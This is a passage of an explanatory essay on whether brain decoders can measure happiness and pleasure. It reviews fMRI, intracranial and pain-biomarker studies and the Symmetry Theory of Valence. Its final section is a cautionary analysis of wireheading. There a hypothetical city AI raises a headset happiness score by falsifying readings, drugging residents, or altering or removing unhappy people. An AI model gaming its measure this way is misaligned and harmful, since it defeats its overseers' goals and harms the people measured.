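Chang's participants rated only how negative they felt, so a stronger feeling was always a worse one. To separate strength from pleasantness, researchers need to induce both pleasure and displeasure in the same people. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this by running liquids into the mouths of 58 people in a scanner. The liquid was chocolate in one session, contained capsaicin (the chemical that makes chillies burn) in another, and was only water in a third. Participants continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt during each 14.5-minute session.

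The researchers defined intensity as the size of the rating and valence as the rating with its sign. If someone gives the chocolate +4 and the capsaicin −4, the two moments have the same intensity and opposite valence. Lee and colleagues started with 48 brain regions that earlier work had linked to pleasure or pain. They found seven whose activity predicted ratings of both pleasure and pain, including the amygdala and parts of the insula, the orbitofrontal cortex and the prefrontal cortex. They used these seven to build one decoder for intensity and another for valence.

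The intensity decoder reached an average r of 0.25 in cross-validation and 0.16 in a separate group of 62 people. For valence, the figures were 0.11 and 0.10. By the formula above, a decoder with an r of 0.10 puts two moments in the right order about 53% of the time. A version that only distinguished the chocolate session from the capsaicin session was right 64% of the time, just enough to meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

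These results are much weaker than Chang's, perhaps because the experiments differed in several ways. Lee and colleagues tried to predict how feelings changed over many minutes, in steps of 25 seconds, whereas Chang and colleagues predicted reactions to brief events and combined several of them. fMRI signals also drift slowly for reasons unrelated to feeling, which makes slow changes in feeling hard to detect. Using all 48 regions did not improve the predictions (r for valence was 0.09).

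For a brain-based measure of happiness, valence matters more than intensity. A device that measured only intensity would give similar scores to a mouthful of chocolate and a burning tongue, and Kahneman's total would be meaningless if half the moments had the wrong sign. The two decoders relied on largely different voxels within the same regions, so the brain seems to handle valence and intensity somewhat separately, and a better instrument might be able to tell them apart.

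### Relief, and the feelings a picture should cause

Relief is one of the few pleasant feelings that researchers can reliably produce in a scanner. In *Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling*, Willems, Van Oudenhove and Vervliet (2025) told 31 people before each trial how likely they were to get an electric shock and how strong it would be. On most trials no shock came, and participants rated how pleasant their relief was from 0 to 100. They reported more relief when the shock had been more likely and when it would have been stronger. We would expect this if relief follows prediction errors, as momentary happiness did in Rutledge's gambling experiments.

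A decoder using the whole brain predicted relief on individual trials with an r of 0.28, cross-validated within the 31 participants. Willems and colleagues note that the regions it picked out still need testing in other people. Removing any one of the regions the researchers had expected to matter, such as the dopamine-producing part of the midbrain or the nucleus accumbens, left the accuracy about the same. Activity in several of these regions did rise or fall with relief, but activity in the nucleus accumbens showed no relation to it, so a relief measure based only on the rat literature would probably have targeted the wrong place.

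Other researchers predict how a stimulus usually makes people feel. For *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions*, Bo, Cui and colleagues (2026) scanned 20 people while they looked at 60 photographs, five times each. They used activity in the amygdala to predict each photograph's standard valence rating, which came from other people. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.16, whether they were based on the detailed pattern of activity or just its average across the amygdala. Almost 99% of the voxels in the core of the amygdala responded more to unpleasant photographs than to pleasant ones. Most of the voxels that responded more to pleasant photographs lay around its edges, and including them improved the predictions.

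Such a decoder may reflect what the photograph shows more than how the person felt about it. The pleasant pictures included sports scenes, for instance. If a participant found sport dull and the amygdala signal correctly reflected this, the analysis would count that as an error.

### Electrodes inside the brain

Some people with epilepsy spend days in hospital with electrodes in their brains so that doctors can find where their seizures start. Researchers can use the same electrodes to study mood, which changes too slowly to capture during an hour in a scanner. For *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity* (2018), Sani, Yang and colleagues needed more than three years to find seven patients with suitable recordings and enough mood reports. According to USC Viterbi's *Researchers Decode Mood from Human Brain Signals* (2018), each report had 24 questions, which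 patients answered by choosing one of seven buttons between opposites such as "depressed" and "happy".

Each patient reported their mood only about a dozen times over several days, while the electrodes produced an enormous amount of data. The researchers therefore had an algorithm select a few informative brain regions for each patient and compress their signals into a simpler description of the brain's overall state, and related only this description to mood. To test the decoder, they left out one report at a time and predicted it from the recordings. The decoder worked in all seven patients, and the regions the algorithm chose were consistently in the limbic system, a group of structures known to be involved in emotion.

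Predicting ordinary mood over days, rather than reactions to pictures, was a real advance. But a dozen reports per person is very little data, and leaving out one report at a time is a fairly lenient test when mood changes slowly. Suppose a patient gradually cheers up while recovering from surgery, and their brain signals also change gradually for an unrelated reason. A decoder trained on Tuesday's and Thursday's data could then predict Wednesday's mood without having found a relationship that would still hold a month later.

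The brain signals that go with mood may also differ between people. Kirkby, Luongo and colleagues (2018), in *An Amygdala-Hippocampus Subnetwork that Encodes Variation in Human Mood*, studied brain recordings from 21 patients. In 13 of them, activity in the amygdala and the hippocampus (a neighbouring structure important for memory) tended to rise and fall together at 13–30 cycles per second. When this coordination became more variable, the patients' mood was worse. The other eight patients did not have this network, so a mood meter that relied on it would not work for them. Those eight were also less anxious by temperament, which suggests the signal may be specific to more anxious people.

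Depressed patients with implanted electrodes are the other main source of such recordings. *Invasive neurophysiology and whole brain connectomics for neural decoding* (Merk, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings from eight patients with electrodes in the subgenual cingulate cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that surgeons stimulate to treat severe depression. The patients saw pleasant, unpleasant and neutral photographs for one second each. Decoders distinguishing between two types of photograph were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As in the amygdala study, the decoders predicted the type of picture, not the patient's mood.

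*Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes work from Sameer Sheth's laboratory that came closer to measuring mood itself. Three severely depressed patients reported their symptoms frequently over nine days while electrodes recorded from a wide network of brain areas. Their symptoms were milder when prefrontal regions showed less low-frequency and more high-frequency activity. A main aim of such work is to let a stimulator respond to a patient's mood, which would make the decoder's output a target for optimization.

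### Happiness as a trait

Happiness over months or years is harder to study because researchers cannot switch it on and off, so they have to compare happier and less happy people. Many use the Subjective Happiness Scale, a short questionnaire about how happy a person is in general. The EEG study *Neural Electrical Correlates of Subjective Happiness* describes what the scale measures as partly emotional and partly cognitive, so a brain measure that matched the scale perfectly would still mix the feelings and judgement that Diener distinguishes.

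The best-known result concerns brain structure. *The structural neural substrate of subjective happiness* (Sato, Kochiyama and colleagues, 2015) compared questionnaires with anatomical brain scans and found that happier people had more grey matter in the right precuneus, an area near the midline, towards the back of the brain, that is active when people think about themselves. A later study, *Resting-state neural activity and connectivity associated with subjective happiness*, found that happier people also had less spontaneous activity there while resting in the scanner. The researchers suggested that happy people may spend less time thinking about themselves.

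The two studies that found evidence for the same region may not be independent. A table in Luo, Lay and colleagues (2025), *Human neural correlates of emotional well-being (EWB)*, lists 51 participants for each study, with the same average age and spread of ages. If these are the same people, chance peculiarities of that group could have affected both results.

Small samples are common in this field. *A multimodal study regarding neural correlates of the subjective well-being* (Jung, Pae and colleagues, 2022) looked voxel by voxel for links between well-being and both grey and white matter in 70 people. *Brain imaging studies of emotional well-being* (Richter, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 95 studies, some with fewer than 15 participants, and found limited agreement about which brain regions or networks matter.

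### Why small samples exaggerate

In Merk's study, patients whose brain signals were easier to decode tended to improve more after six months of stimulation, with a correlation of 0.79. But this correlation is based on only eight patients, so it is very uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.96.

This uncertainty alone would make some estimates too high and others too low. Reported correlations are too high on average when researchers search many places in the brain and report only those that pass a threshold. Suppose the true correlation between happiness and the size of some region is 0.2, and researchers report only results with p < 0.001. With 51 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to pass, so the researchers will either miss the effect or report it as more than twice its real size. The chance of passing is only about 3% at any one location,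 but a search of the whole brain gives them many chances. With 1,000 participants, the threshold falls to about 0.10, so they would usually find the effect and estimate its size about right.

The remedy is to find the region in one group of people and measure the correlation in another. Sicorello, Gianaros and colleagues (2026), in *The functional neurobiology of dispositions towards negative emotions*, did this with neuroticism, a person's general tendency to experience negative emotions. They picked the region whose activity correlated most strongly with neuroticism in half of their participants, and found no clear association in the other half.

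### What has replicated

To look for consistent results, Luo and colleagues pooled the brain locations reported in earlier studies and tested whether these locations cluster more than chance would predict. Their broad definition of emotional well-being covers positive feeling, life satisfaction, quality of life, a sense of meaning and the pursuit of goals.

In 16 experiments that scanned people during a task, those with higher well-being tended to show different activity in the left pallidum. In seven experiments with people at rest, the difference tended to be in the right superior temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain. The seven studies of brain structure had no significant location in common, so this analysis did not replicate the precuneus result. But seven studies are too few to rule that result out, and Luo and colleagues cite advice that the kind of test they used needs about 17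 experiments.

The pallidum result is interesting because the ventral pallidum contains one of the hotspots that increase liking in rats. But the five experiments that reported the left pallidum came from only three papers, with 130 participants in total. The result held in 15 of 16 checks that each left out one experiment, but no check left out two experiments from the same paper. When Luo and colleagues looked up the location in a large database of brain studies, the closest matches were terms such as "monetary", "incentive" and "reward anticipation". Happy people may therefore differ in how they respond to the prospect of a reward, which would be closer to wanting than to liking.

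The other result has similar problems. Four of the seven resting studies each had between 276 and 294 young participants with almost identical average ages, so they may also share many participants. The database linked the location to pitch, tone and speech, which fits hearing at least as well as social understanding, the researchers' suggestion.

Even if both results hold up, they show only where in the brain to look. The method does not use the strength of each correlation, so it cannot show how accurately a scan of the pallidum would predict anyone's happiness.

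### The same brain on different days, and different brains

Sicorello and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between tracking one person's feelings and telling people apart. They used scans of 338 people looking at neutral and distressing scenes, and of 424 looking at faces. When they predicted how each person's negative feelings changed during the scenes, the average correlation was 0.88. This is close to Chang's 0.85, but the two studies drew on the same dataset, so it is not independent confirmation.

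The researchers then tried to predict how the same people differed from one another. None of their first 12 models predicted neuroticism. When they tried its components, such as anxiety and depression, they had some success with vulnerability to stress. The correlation was 0.21 in cross-validation and 0.19 in 102 people they had held out. In a final, exploratory round, they fitted 1,176 models to 14 traits and other measures, and no correlation exceeded 0.30. The highest correlation is probably slightly inflated because it is the best of more than a thousand attempts.

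One reason for the gap is that some people's brains respond more strongly than others to everything they see. We can write a decoder's output as

reading = a + b × feeling

where a is an offset that differs from person to person. Suppose that b is 2, and that Ana has an offset of 8 and Ben one of −4. Over three photographs, Ana rates her distress at 1, 2 and 3, so her readings are 10, 12 and 14. Ben's ratings are 3, 4 and 5, and his readings are 2, 4 and 6. The decoder tracks each of them perfectly, with r = 1, but its average reading is 12 for Ana and 4 for Ben, even though Ben is the more distressed.

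Smaller offsets can also cause trouble. If their standard deviation across people is three times that of the part of the reading that reflects feeling, and the two are unrelated, then the correlation between readings and feelings across people is 1/√(1 + 9), or about 0.32, even if the decoder makes no mistakes within any one person. Sicorello and colleagues found large differences of this kind. People with a strong response in one brain network usually had strong responses in the others too, with an average correlation of 0.68 between networks during the scenes.

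Removing these offsets does not solve the problem, because a trait is more than an average of someone's feelings in a scanner. Neuroticism was almost uncorrelated with how much distress participants reported at the photographs (r = 0.03), so even a perfect reading of what they felt would have revealed almost nothing about their neuroticism. The pattern that predicted vulnerability to stress did not resemble established patterns for momentary emotion, and it depended most on regions involved in vision and movement. Sicorello and colleagues suggest that people who are vulnerable to stress may differ more in how they interpret unpleasant events and prepare to act on them than in how bad they feel.

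The table shows how much the figures depend on what researchers tried to predict. Where it gives two figures, the second comes from people whose data were not used to build the decoder.

| Study | People | What the researchers predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 121, then 61 | A person's changing distress at photographs | r = 0.85, then 0.92 (0.66 for single photographs) |
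| Lee and colleagues | 58, then 62 | Intensity of feeling during chocolate and capsaicin | r = 0.25, then 0.16 |
| Lee and colleagues | 58, then 62 | Valence during chocolate and capsaicin | r = 0.11, then 0.10 |
| Willems and colleagues | 31 | Pleasantness of relief | r = 0.28 |
| Bo and colleagues | 20 | Standard valence ratings of photographs | r = 0.16 |
| Merk and colleagues | 8 patients | Type of photograph | 62% (chance 50%) |
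| Sicorello and colleagues | 338 | A person's changing distress at scenes | r = 0.88 |
| Sicorello and colleagues | 236, then 102 | Differences in vulnerability to stress | r = 0.21, then 0.19 |

A decoder with these strengths might help someone learn which parts of their week distress them. It would be of little use to a government comparing how happy people are in two towns, or to an employer comparing two members of staff. Even for the individual, the readings might not be a valid measure of well-being.

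The highest figures all concern distress at photographs, and happiness may be harder to read. The pleasant feelings in these experiments came from sips of chocolate and from escaping a shock, and the recordings of mood over several days came from people with epilepsy or severe depression. In Sicorello's exploratory models, brain activity predicted positive affect (how often people feel enthusiastic, alert or otherwise good) less well than any other trait. That may be partly because the participants were looking at upsetting pictures and frightened faces. Sicorello and colleagues argue that a task has to match the trait it is meant to reveal. If they are right, a fair test of happiness would need to scan people while they enjoy themselves.

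## Could a brain measure replace a person's own report?

No existing brain marker could replace a person's own report. Researchers train decoders on people's reports, so they need another reason to believe a decoder when it contradicts the person. The decoder would also have to respond to pleasure itself, not to whatever usually accompanies it, and the same score would have to indicate the same level of pleasure in different people. Life satisfaction is a judgement, so it may not have the kind of marker that pleasure might have.

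### When the marker and the person disagree

Most of the research on this problem concerns pain, partly because money can depend on whether someone is really in pain. *Legal and ethical issues of using brain imaging to diagnose pain* (Davis, 2016) discusses the "painometer", a scan that courts and insurers might want for measuring a claimant's pain objectively.

Mouraux and Iannetti (2018), in *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, point out that patients may exaggerate pain to get attention, or play it down so as not to seem weak. But they also argue that the only way to test another measure of pain is to compare it with what people say. If a brain marker always matches the report, there is little reason to pay for a scanner, as *Beyond Patient Reported Pain* acknowledges. When the two differ, we need some way to tell which is wrong.

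Thermometers once raised the same problem. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust early thermometers because the readings agreed with touch in obvious cases, such as ice and boiling water. Today we trust the thermometer over our hands. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermometer gives a single reading, and we can explain why the two hands feel different temperatures. Thermometers also had to agree with one another. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared differently built thermometers of the same type to find out which type gave consistent readings. Thermodynamics later defined temperature in a way that did not depend on any particular liquid or gas.

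Brain markers have met only the first requirement for replacing people's reports, which is to match them. Chang's decoder identified which photographs people said distressed them most. But decoders of pleasant feeling don't consistently rely on the same brain regions, and no established theory predicts when people's reports will be wrong and by how much.

The comparison with temperature also has a limit, because pleasure is itself the feeling we want to measure. Physicists could conclude that touch is a poor guide to temperature. Metal, for example, feels colder than wood at the same temperature because it draws heat from the hand faster. A brain marker might correct someone's memory of a feeling, or the number they chose for it, but if it contradicted the feeling itself, the marker would be wrong.

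Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, applied heat of 48 °C to 101 people in a scanner. The participants' average pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 out of 10. The researchers then used the Neurologic Pain Signature, a decoder that others had developed to detect physical pain. It responded to the heat in every participant, but the strength of its response was unrelated to how much pain they reported (r = 0.002). A decoder trained on the new data showed no clear relationship either (r = 0.13). The scanner could distinguish 47 °C from 48 °C within the same people, so crude measurement alone does not explain these results.

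Hoeppli and colleagues concluded that the reports reflected real differences in pain rather than differences in how people used the scale. People who reported little pain needed a larger rise from 43 °C before their ratings reliably went up, which suggests that they were less sensitive. The groups also had similar scores for anxiety and for the tendency to catastrophise about pain. This is reasonable evidence, but the temperature finding relies on the same ratings that were in doubt. Someone who rates every mild pain near zero would also appear to need a larger rise.

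### How much disagreement is just noise?

Even a marker of exactly the right thing would sometimes disagree with the report, because both contain random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from such error. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of marker × reliability of report)

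If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the highest correlation we can expect between them is √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75, even if the true correlation is 1. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.40.

A decoder can become more accurate than the reports it is fitted to if the errors in those reports are random. Suppose someone has the same feeling on many occasions, with the same brain activity, but rates it 5 on some days and 7 on others. A decoder fitted to all these ratings will predict about 6, because the errors cancel out. If a person with that brain activity then gives a rating of 9, we have some reason to think the rating is a mistake.

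Shared biases do not cancel out in this way. If everyone adds a point to seem cheerful, a decoder trained on their reports will add a point too. Its estimate might therefore justify rejecting one careless answer, but it cannot reveal that a whole society overstates its happiness.

### From brain activity back to feeling

A typical experiment produces a feeling and records the brain activity that goes with it. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* calls this forward inference. Decoding requires reverse inference, from the activity to the feeling, which is risky when the same activity can accompany several mental states.

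Suppose that a region is active in 80% of pleasant episodes and 40% of other episodes, and that 30% of all episodes are pleasant. If we see the region active, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the episode is pleasant:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

Of 100 episodes, 30 are pleasant. The region is active in 24 of those and in 28 of the other 70. It is twice as likely to be active when an episode is pleasant, but most of the episodes in which it is active (28 of 52) are not pleasant.

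The answer also depends on how common pleasant episodes are. On a good holiday, when 70% of episodes are pleasant, the same activity would mean an 82% chance of pleasure. For someone with depression who enjoys only 10% of episodes, the chance would be 18%. For the chance to reach 90% in the original example, the region would have to be active in fewer than 4% of episodes that are not pleasant.

Decoders that use patterns across the whole brain can do better than this by combining many weak clues. But *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* noted in 2017 that high accuracy usually came from distinguishing a few specific stimuli or tasks. There was little evidence at the time that such decoders would work in new experiments or with new groups of people.

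Pain research shows how easily reverse inference can go wrong. Painful stimuli activate a well-known set of brain regions, and the response often grows with the pain. Mouraux and Iannetti explain that painless but attention-grabbing sounds, touches and sights produce largely the same response, as do normally painful stimuli in people born unable to feel pain. A university press release nonetheless announced that newborns experience pain as adults do, on the grounds that their brains "light up" in a similar way. That conclusion would follow only if this activity never occurred without pain.

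Mouraux and Iannetti recommend asking how selective a response is, meaning how much more strongly it accompanies pain than other states. Nobody could prove that it is completely specific to pain, because that would mean testing every possible situation without pain. They want researchers to compare pain with painless sensations that are equally unpleasant, attention-grabbing and important to the person, such as the sound of fingernails on a blackboard.

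A good test of a pleasure marker would need similar controls. It might compare an enjoyable drink with a drug that the person craves just as strongly but no longer enjoys. Lee's experiment with chocolate and capsaicin could separate pleasantness from intensity, but not liking from wanting.

### Zero, units and other people

Even if a marker responded only to pleasure and displeasure, adding its readings into a total would require a zero point. The fMRI signal does not provide one, because it shows changes from a baseline and no level of it marks a neutral feeling. A decoder takes its zero from the rating scale, where one person may use the midpoint to mean "neither good nor bad" and another to mean "normal for me".

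A mistake about where the neutral point lies can change which of two periods appears better. Four hours at +2 total 8, and two hours at +5 total 10, so the shorter period appears better. If the true neutral point is two points lower, the hours should be scored +4 and +7, and the longer period is better, by 16 to 14.

Adding pleasure and pain together also requires a common unit. Lu-Lerner points out that it is unclear what it would mean to say that Violet's suffering today is twice the magnitude of her happiness yesterday. We could ask Violet how much of yesterday's happiness would make up for today's suffering, but then the comparison would depend on her judgement and on her memory of at least one of the two days.

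Comparing well-being between people is harder still. One approach, the zero-one rule, avoids feelings by giving each person's most preferred outcome a score of 1 and their least preferred outcome a score of 0. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, objects that the rule counts two people as equally well off when each has their first choice, even though one might be depressed and the other delighted.

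Sevilla concludes that we need to compare mental states, and argues that brains make this possible. On this view, each type of mental state occurs exactly when a corresponding type of brain state does. If one pain is more intense than another, something in the brain must differ too. Once scientists know which feature of the brain corresponds to intensity, they can measure it in two people and see who is in more pain.

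One objection is that scientists would have to discover this feature by asking people how they feel. Sevilla accepts this, but thinks reports are trustworthy enough in "privileged circumstances" such as well-run experiments. That may be true when we compare one person's feelings at different times. But suppose Ben feels twice as much pain as Ana at every level of activity in some region, and each of them uses 10 for the worst pain they can imagine. Their ratings could rise with the activity in the same way, so even a perfectly run experiment would not reveal the difference.

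Another difficulty is that no two brains are alike. Sevilla's principle implies that people in identical brain states feel the same, but it does not specify which differences between brains matter. If Ana has more cells than Ben in a region involved in pain, the same average activity per cell could mean that she feels the same amount of pain as he does, or more.

The evidence so far is not encouraging. Sevilla's main example is that people feel pain exactly when the anterior cingulate cortex is active, but that region also responds to painless stimuli. *Biomarkers for Chronic Pain* reports that brain imaging has been limited to predicting changes within one person, because the models differ between people. Hoeppli and colleagues found the same limitation with heat.

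These failures do not refute Sevilla, since fMRI may be too coarse to detect the relevant feature. If the principle is right, there is a fact about whether Ana or Ben is in more pain, and a better instrument might reveal it. Sevilla thinks it could take centuries before we can read minds precisely enough for such decisions.

### Judgements about a whole life

Pleasure happens at a particular time, so it makes sense to look for brain activity that accompanies it. But most people who are satisfied with their lives are not thinking about their satisfaction at any given moment, just as most people who know the capital of France are not thinking about Paris. If someone is scanned while making breakfast, there may be no judgement about their life for the scan to detect.

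If researchers scanned people while they considered how their lives were going, the brain activity might mostly reflect the effort of remembering and comparing, which could be similar whether people judge their lives to be going well or badly. Two people might also reach the same judgment for different reasons, one because of her children and the other because of his music.

A brain measure would also have less to correct. If someone sincerely judges that their life deserves 8 out of 10, that judgement is what the survey is meant to measure. A brain marker could reveal a lie or a slip, but not that the person's standards were too low, because choosing those standards is part of making the judgement.

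Perhaps feelings and judgements contribute to an overall attitude towards one's life, which might have its own marker. Sevilla considers this possibility and leaves it open. Someone can love their family, be ashamed of their career and feel anxious for no particular reason, and these attitudes may not combine into an overall one. If they don't, no marker could supply the weights that a composite score needs.

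### Is valence a definite physical property?

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), an organisation that studies consciousness, hopes to solve several of these problems at once by discovering what valence is. In its best-known proposal, *Principia Qualia*, Johnson (2017) starts by assuming that every conscious experience has a mathematical object that represents it exactly, that this object has a structure, perhaps a geometrical one, and that valence is a real quantity that we could calculate from the object with a fairly simple formula.

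Johnson reasons that valence is probably a property of the whole object, since we can feel good or bad overall. He also notes that pleasant music has an elegant mathematical structure, that even young infants prefer harmonious sounds, and that hearing two favourite songs at once is worse than hearing either alone. From these and other clues, he hypothesises that the more symmetrical the object is, the more pleasant the experience.

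An object is symmetrical if some change leaves it the same, such as turning a snowflake by a sixth of a circle. Johnson admits that a direct test is a long way off, but suggests indirect ones. Symmetrical patterns have shorter descriptions, so if pleasant brain states are more symmetrical, they should be easier to compress than unpleasant ones when people are equally conscious. Another test would use magnetic pulses to stimulate the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Pulses at rates in a harmonious series, such as 1, 2, 4 and 6 cycles per second, should feel much better than pulses at slightly mismatched rates, such as 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02.

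If such predictions held across many kinds of experience, the theory could do for valence what thermodynamics did for temperature. It would give researchers a reason to overrule a person's report, and perhaps a scale that works for everyone. They would still need to find the neutral point, because valence becomes negative where pleasure turns into pain, and an amount of symmetry does not obviously do the same. QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* describes the hypothesis as a law of nature that applies to every conscious system.

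The main difficulty is that nobody knows which mathematical object should represent an experience, and the choice affects the answer. A circle looks the same however far we turn it. If we stretch it to twice its width, it becomes an ellipse, which looks the same only after half a turn. We can reverse the stretch exactly, so no information is lost, but the ellipse has much less symmetry. In the same way, two complete descriptions of one experience could contain different amounts of symmetry. QRI recognises this problem and suggests choosing the object that requires the simplest transformation of the brain data. It also expects any plausible objects to have similar amounts of symmetry, but this can't be tested until someone specifies the objects.

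The evidence from music is also weaker than it looks. Harmonious sounds might cause pleasure because our brains process them easily, in which case symmetry would be one trigger of pleasure among many. *A Review of Principia Qualia* objects that the theory jumps from physics to experience without explaining the chemistry, neuroscience and psychology in between, and that correlations with symmetry would show little without such an explanation. In reply, Johnson argued that symmetry often appears at several scales, so one theory might be able to connect these levels.

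The review favours functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Coins, banknotes and bank balances, for example, share no interesting physical property, but they all count as money because of how people use them. Similarly, we may call a state pleasure because it holds our attention, makes us want to continue, teaches us to repeat what we did and makes other things seem better. If separate brain processes do these jobs, "pleasure" may not name any single thing in the brain. The separation of liking from wanting gives this view some support, although a defender of QRI could say that liking is the real pleasure and the rest are its usual effects.

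A functionalist can still accept a brain measure for people. All human brains developed in broadly the same way, so the same processes may do the same jobs in most of us. But there might be several reasonable ways to combine measurements of these processes into one number, and no further fact about which number is the true amount of pleasure.

### Infants, animals and artificial minds

A brain measure would be most useful for people who cannot report their feelings, but it is also hardest to calibrate for them. Mouraux and Iannetti warn that the brains of infants and of people with disorders of consciousness can differ physiologically from those of healthy adults, so a marker that works in one group may fail in another. They add that facial expressions, heart rate or pupil size might be easier to use.

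Negative results are especially hard to interpret. *Disorders of Consciousness* points out that researchers can find good evidence of consciousness or pain but cannot prove that either is absent. For ethical reasons, researchers give unresponsive patients much milder stimuli than the pains of illness. A patient whose scan shows no response to a weak electrical pulse might still feel pain from a kidney stone.

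In other mammals, researchers can look for a marker in brain structures like ours and check it against the taste-reactivity test. If the two agree, the marker probably registers something like pleasure. The argument is weaker for animals less like us. An octopus has a very different brain and no facial expressions that we know how to read, so we have less reason to expect a human marker to work and fewer ways to check it.

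A computer has no blood flow or brain regions to compare with ours. Some AI systems can produce reports, and researchers have begun experiments on their apparent well-being. But language models learn from human writing, much of it about feelings, so they could describe pleasure fluently without feeling any.

Any measure would therefore depend heavily on a theory of consciousness. According to *a review of principia qualia*, Giulio Tononi, whose integrated information theory inspired Johnson's approach, holds that a digital computer would experience almost nothing even if it ran a faithful simulation of a person's brain. A functionalist would expect the simulation to feel much as the person does. Both would expect the simulation to report the same happiness as the person, so we could not use its reports to decide which of them was right.

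## Why does optimising a brain measure invite wireheading?

Improving people's lives is only one way to raise a brain measure, and often not the easiest. The argument that optimising the measure therefore leads to wireheading has five steps:

1. A system chooses its actions to make M(b) as high as possible. Here b is the state of someone's brain, and M is the formula that turns recordings of it into a number.
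2. Researchers fitted M to ordinary brain states.
3. Some actions change b directly, or change the output of M, without improving the rest of the person's life.
4. For a capable enough system, some of these actions cost less than improving lives, or raise the number further.
5. So the system takes them.

Optimising a brain measure M would invite wireheading even if M were accurate for every possible brain state. The limits of the data create a separate problem, because a person with a very high score might not even feel good.

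The claim that tampering is easier than improving people's lives is the most open to dispute. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on wireheading, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that corrupting our means of measuring value is much easier than achieving what we value. Habituation strengthens his case. The happiness from a pay rise fades as expectations catch up, so a system that tried to keep the reading high without tampering would have to keep improving people's circumstances, while tampering with the instrument might take only one action.

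For a weak system, doing the intended task may still be easier than tampering with the measure. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program can get its reward only by winning, but a much more intelligent one could alter its sensors so that they always register the maximum. We would therefore learn little about the more intelligent program from the good behaviour of the weaker one.

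### Four ways to raise the number

Suppose a city gives every resident a headset that estimates how pleasant they feel, and puts an AI system in charge of raising the average. The system could wirehead the measure in four ways:

- It could falsify the reading, for example by altering the data on their way from the headsets to the city's database. Nobody's brain would change.
- It could drive the marker without the feeling. If the headsets detected dopamine, a drug that released more of it might raise the average by making residents want things more, without making them enjoy anything more.
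- It could produce the feeling directly, with a drug or an electric current that gives residents real pleasure whatever else is happening to them.
- It could alter or replace the people it measures. If three residents score 8, 7 and 3, their average is 6. If the unhappiest one dies or leaves the city, the average rises to 7.5. The system could also change residents' brains so that small things delight them.

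Better security would prevent only the first of these, since in the other three the headsets work as their makers intended.

### How a decoder can fail at high scores

Consider a decoder that adds up 100 features of brain activity and gives each one a weight of 0.1:

M = 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ + … + 0.1x₁₀₀

Suppose that in ordinary life the features vary independently, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the score is then 100 × 0.1² = 1, so its standard deviation is also 1. About 95% of moments score between −2 and 2, and only about one in 740 scores above 3.

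A system that could set every feature to 3 would get a score of 100 × 0.1 × 3 = 30. Each feature would still be within its natural range, since each exceeds 3 about once in 740 moments, but the combination would be new. When ordinary life produces a score of 3, the features average only 0.3. The chance that all 100 features exceed 3 at the same moment is about 1 in 10²⁸⁷, so no training data will include such a moment, and we have no evidence of how it would feel.

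To see how badly this could go, suppose that pleasure actually depends on the score like this:

pleasure = M − M²/20

For scores between −2 and 2, the second term is never larger than 0.2. Over ordinary moments the correlation between score and pleasure is above 0.99, so researchers would think their decoder worked almost perfectly. At a score of 10, pleasure would be 5, the most this person can feel. At 20 it would be back to 0, and at 30 it would be −15, far worse than anything in the data. A formula in which pleasure levels off at high scores could fit the ordinary moments about as well, and so could a straight line.

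A score of 30 might not be possible in a real brain, because the features depend on one another and perhaps no drug or current can raise them all together. But the system would produce brain states outside the range of the data long before the score reached 30. Setting every feature to 1, a level that each one exceeds about 16% of the time, already gives a score of 10.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

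In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it to control something, which is now known as Goodhart's law. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social indicators. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives familiar examples. Teachers judged by exam results teach to the test, and scientists judged by their number of publications split their work into more papers with less in each.

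Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that can produce this result. In the mildest, called regressional, a reading is the true feeling plus random error, so the highest readings tend to combine good feelings with large upward errors. When feeling and error vary equally, a reading 4 points above average reflects, on average, 2 points of feeling and 2 of error. This happens with any imperfect measure and doesn't require wireheading. If the city simply funded the parks with the highest readings, people would enjoy them less than the readings suggested, but the parks would still be better than average.

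Extremal failures happen when optimisation pushes the system into conditions unlike those in the data. This happened in the decoder example, where a term that was too small to notice became the largest in the formula. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes beyond some point. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Driving the marker to extreme levels could cause either failure. Altering or replacing people risks a change of regime, since researchers fitted the decoder to human brains as they are now.

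Causal failures come from intervening at the wrong point. We can picture the city's measure as the end of a chain:

good life → feeling → marker → reading

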